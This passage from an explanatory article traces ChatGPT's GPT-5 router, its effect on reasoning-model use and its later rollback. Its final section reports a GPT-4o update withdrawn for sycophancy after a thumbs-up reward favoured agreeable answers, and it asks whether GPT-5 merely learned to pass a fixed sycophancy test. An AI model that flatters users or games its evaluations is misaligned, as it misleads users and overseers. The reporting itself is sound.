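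Some of the anger was about things other than routing. Some users missed GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced, and others disliked losing control over which model answered. Jiaxuan You, who helped create GraphRouter, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, producing subtle contradictions, but he could not confirm this. There is no evidence that exploration caused any of these problems, and a broken router can give bad answers without exploring.

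### More reasoning, then less routing

The router led people to use reasoning models more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said shortly after the launch that use of these models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported similar first-day increases of sevenfold for free users and nearly 3.5-fold for paying users.

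These figures measure use but not whether users benefited. Many free users got a reasoning model for the first time, and some surely got better answers. But they also waited longer, often without having asked for more thorough reasoning.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. In a notice quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, the company said it made the change to give users more choice and that they could still select Thinking themselves. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost, since the default was now OpenAI's cheapest model and many people would never switch from it.

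According to The Decoder's summary of the WIRED report that broke the story, a source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

The claim about daily use is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed source, and The Decoder gives no figure for the decline. It is hard to know how much of any decline the router caused without comparing similar users who did and didn't have it. Daily use is also an imperfect measure of quality, since someone who gets a complete answer may have less reason to return.

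Other evidence also suggests that delay matters. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning model's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, which affected people who had chosen longer reasoning. OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later. A check on each setting before release, like Amazon's checks on each intent, might have caught the mistake.

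OpenAI had also used the router for safety, sending sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. In October, it announced that it would instead send them to an updated version of the fast model, which it said now handled them just as well. Gizmodo and The Decoder nevertheless both describe the December change as ending this protection.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that the company moved it into a settings menu in March 2026 and retired it for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September. ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons, but otherwise Plus and Pro users now choose how much reasoning they want. Free and Go users have a "Think" button for harder questions.

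This gives users more control over the wait, but it brings back the problem the router was meant to solve. Someone who doesn't know that a question needs careful reasoning may never select it, and will get a worse answer without realising a better one was available.

### When users approve of a bad answer

User approval can also be a misleading reward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o four days after announcing it, citing "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)". The company later explained in a follow-up post that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update changed the model itself, but a router that learns from users' preferences could have the same problem if it favours whichever model gives the most flattering answers.

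For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. In a test on fixed conversations, where lower scores are better, the fast GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. OpenAI also found in early A/B tests that sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live results make it unlikely that the model had only learned to pass the fixed test. Both measurements still depend on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy, so flattery that its scoring overlooks could persist.
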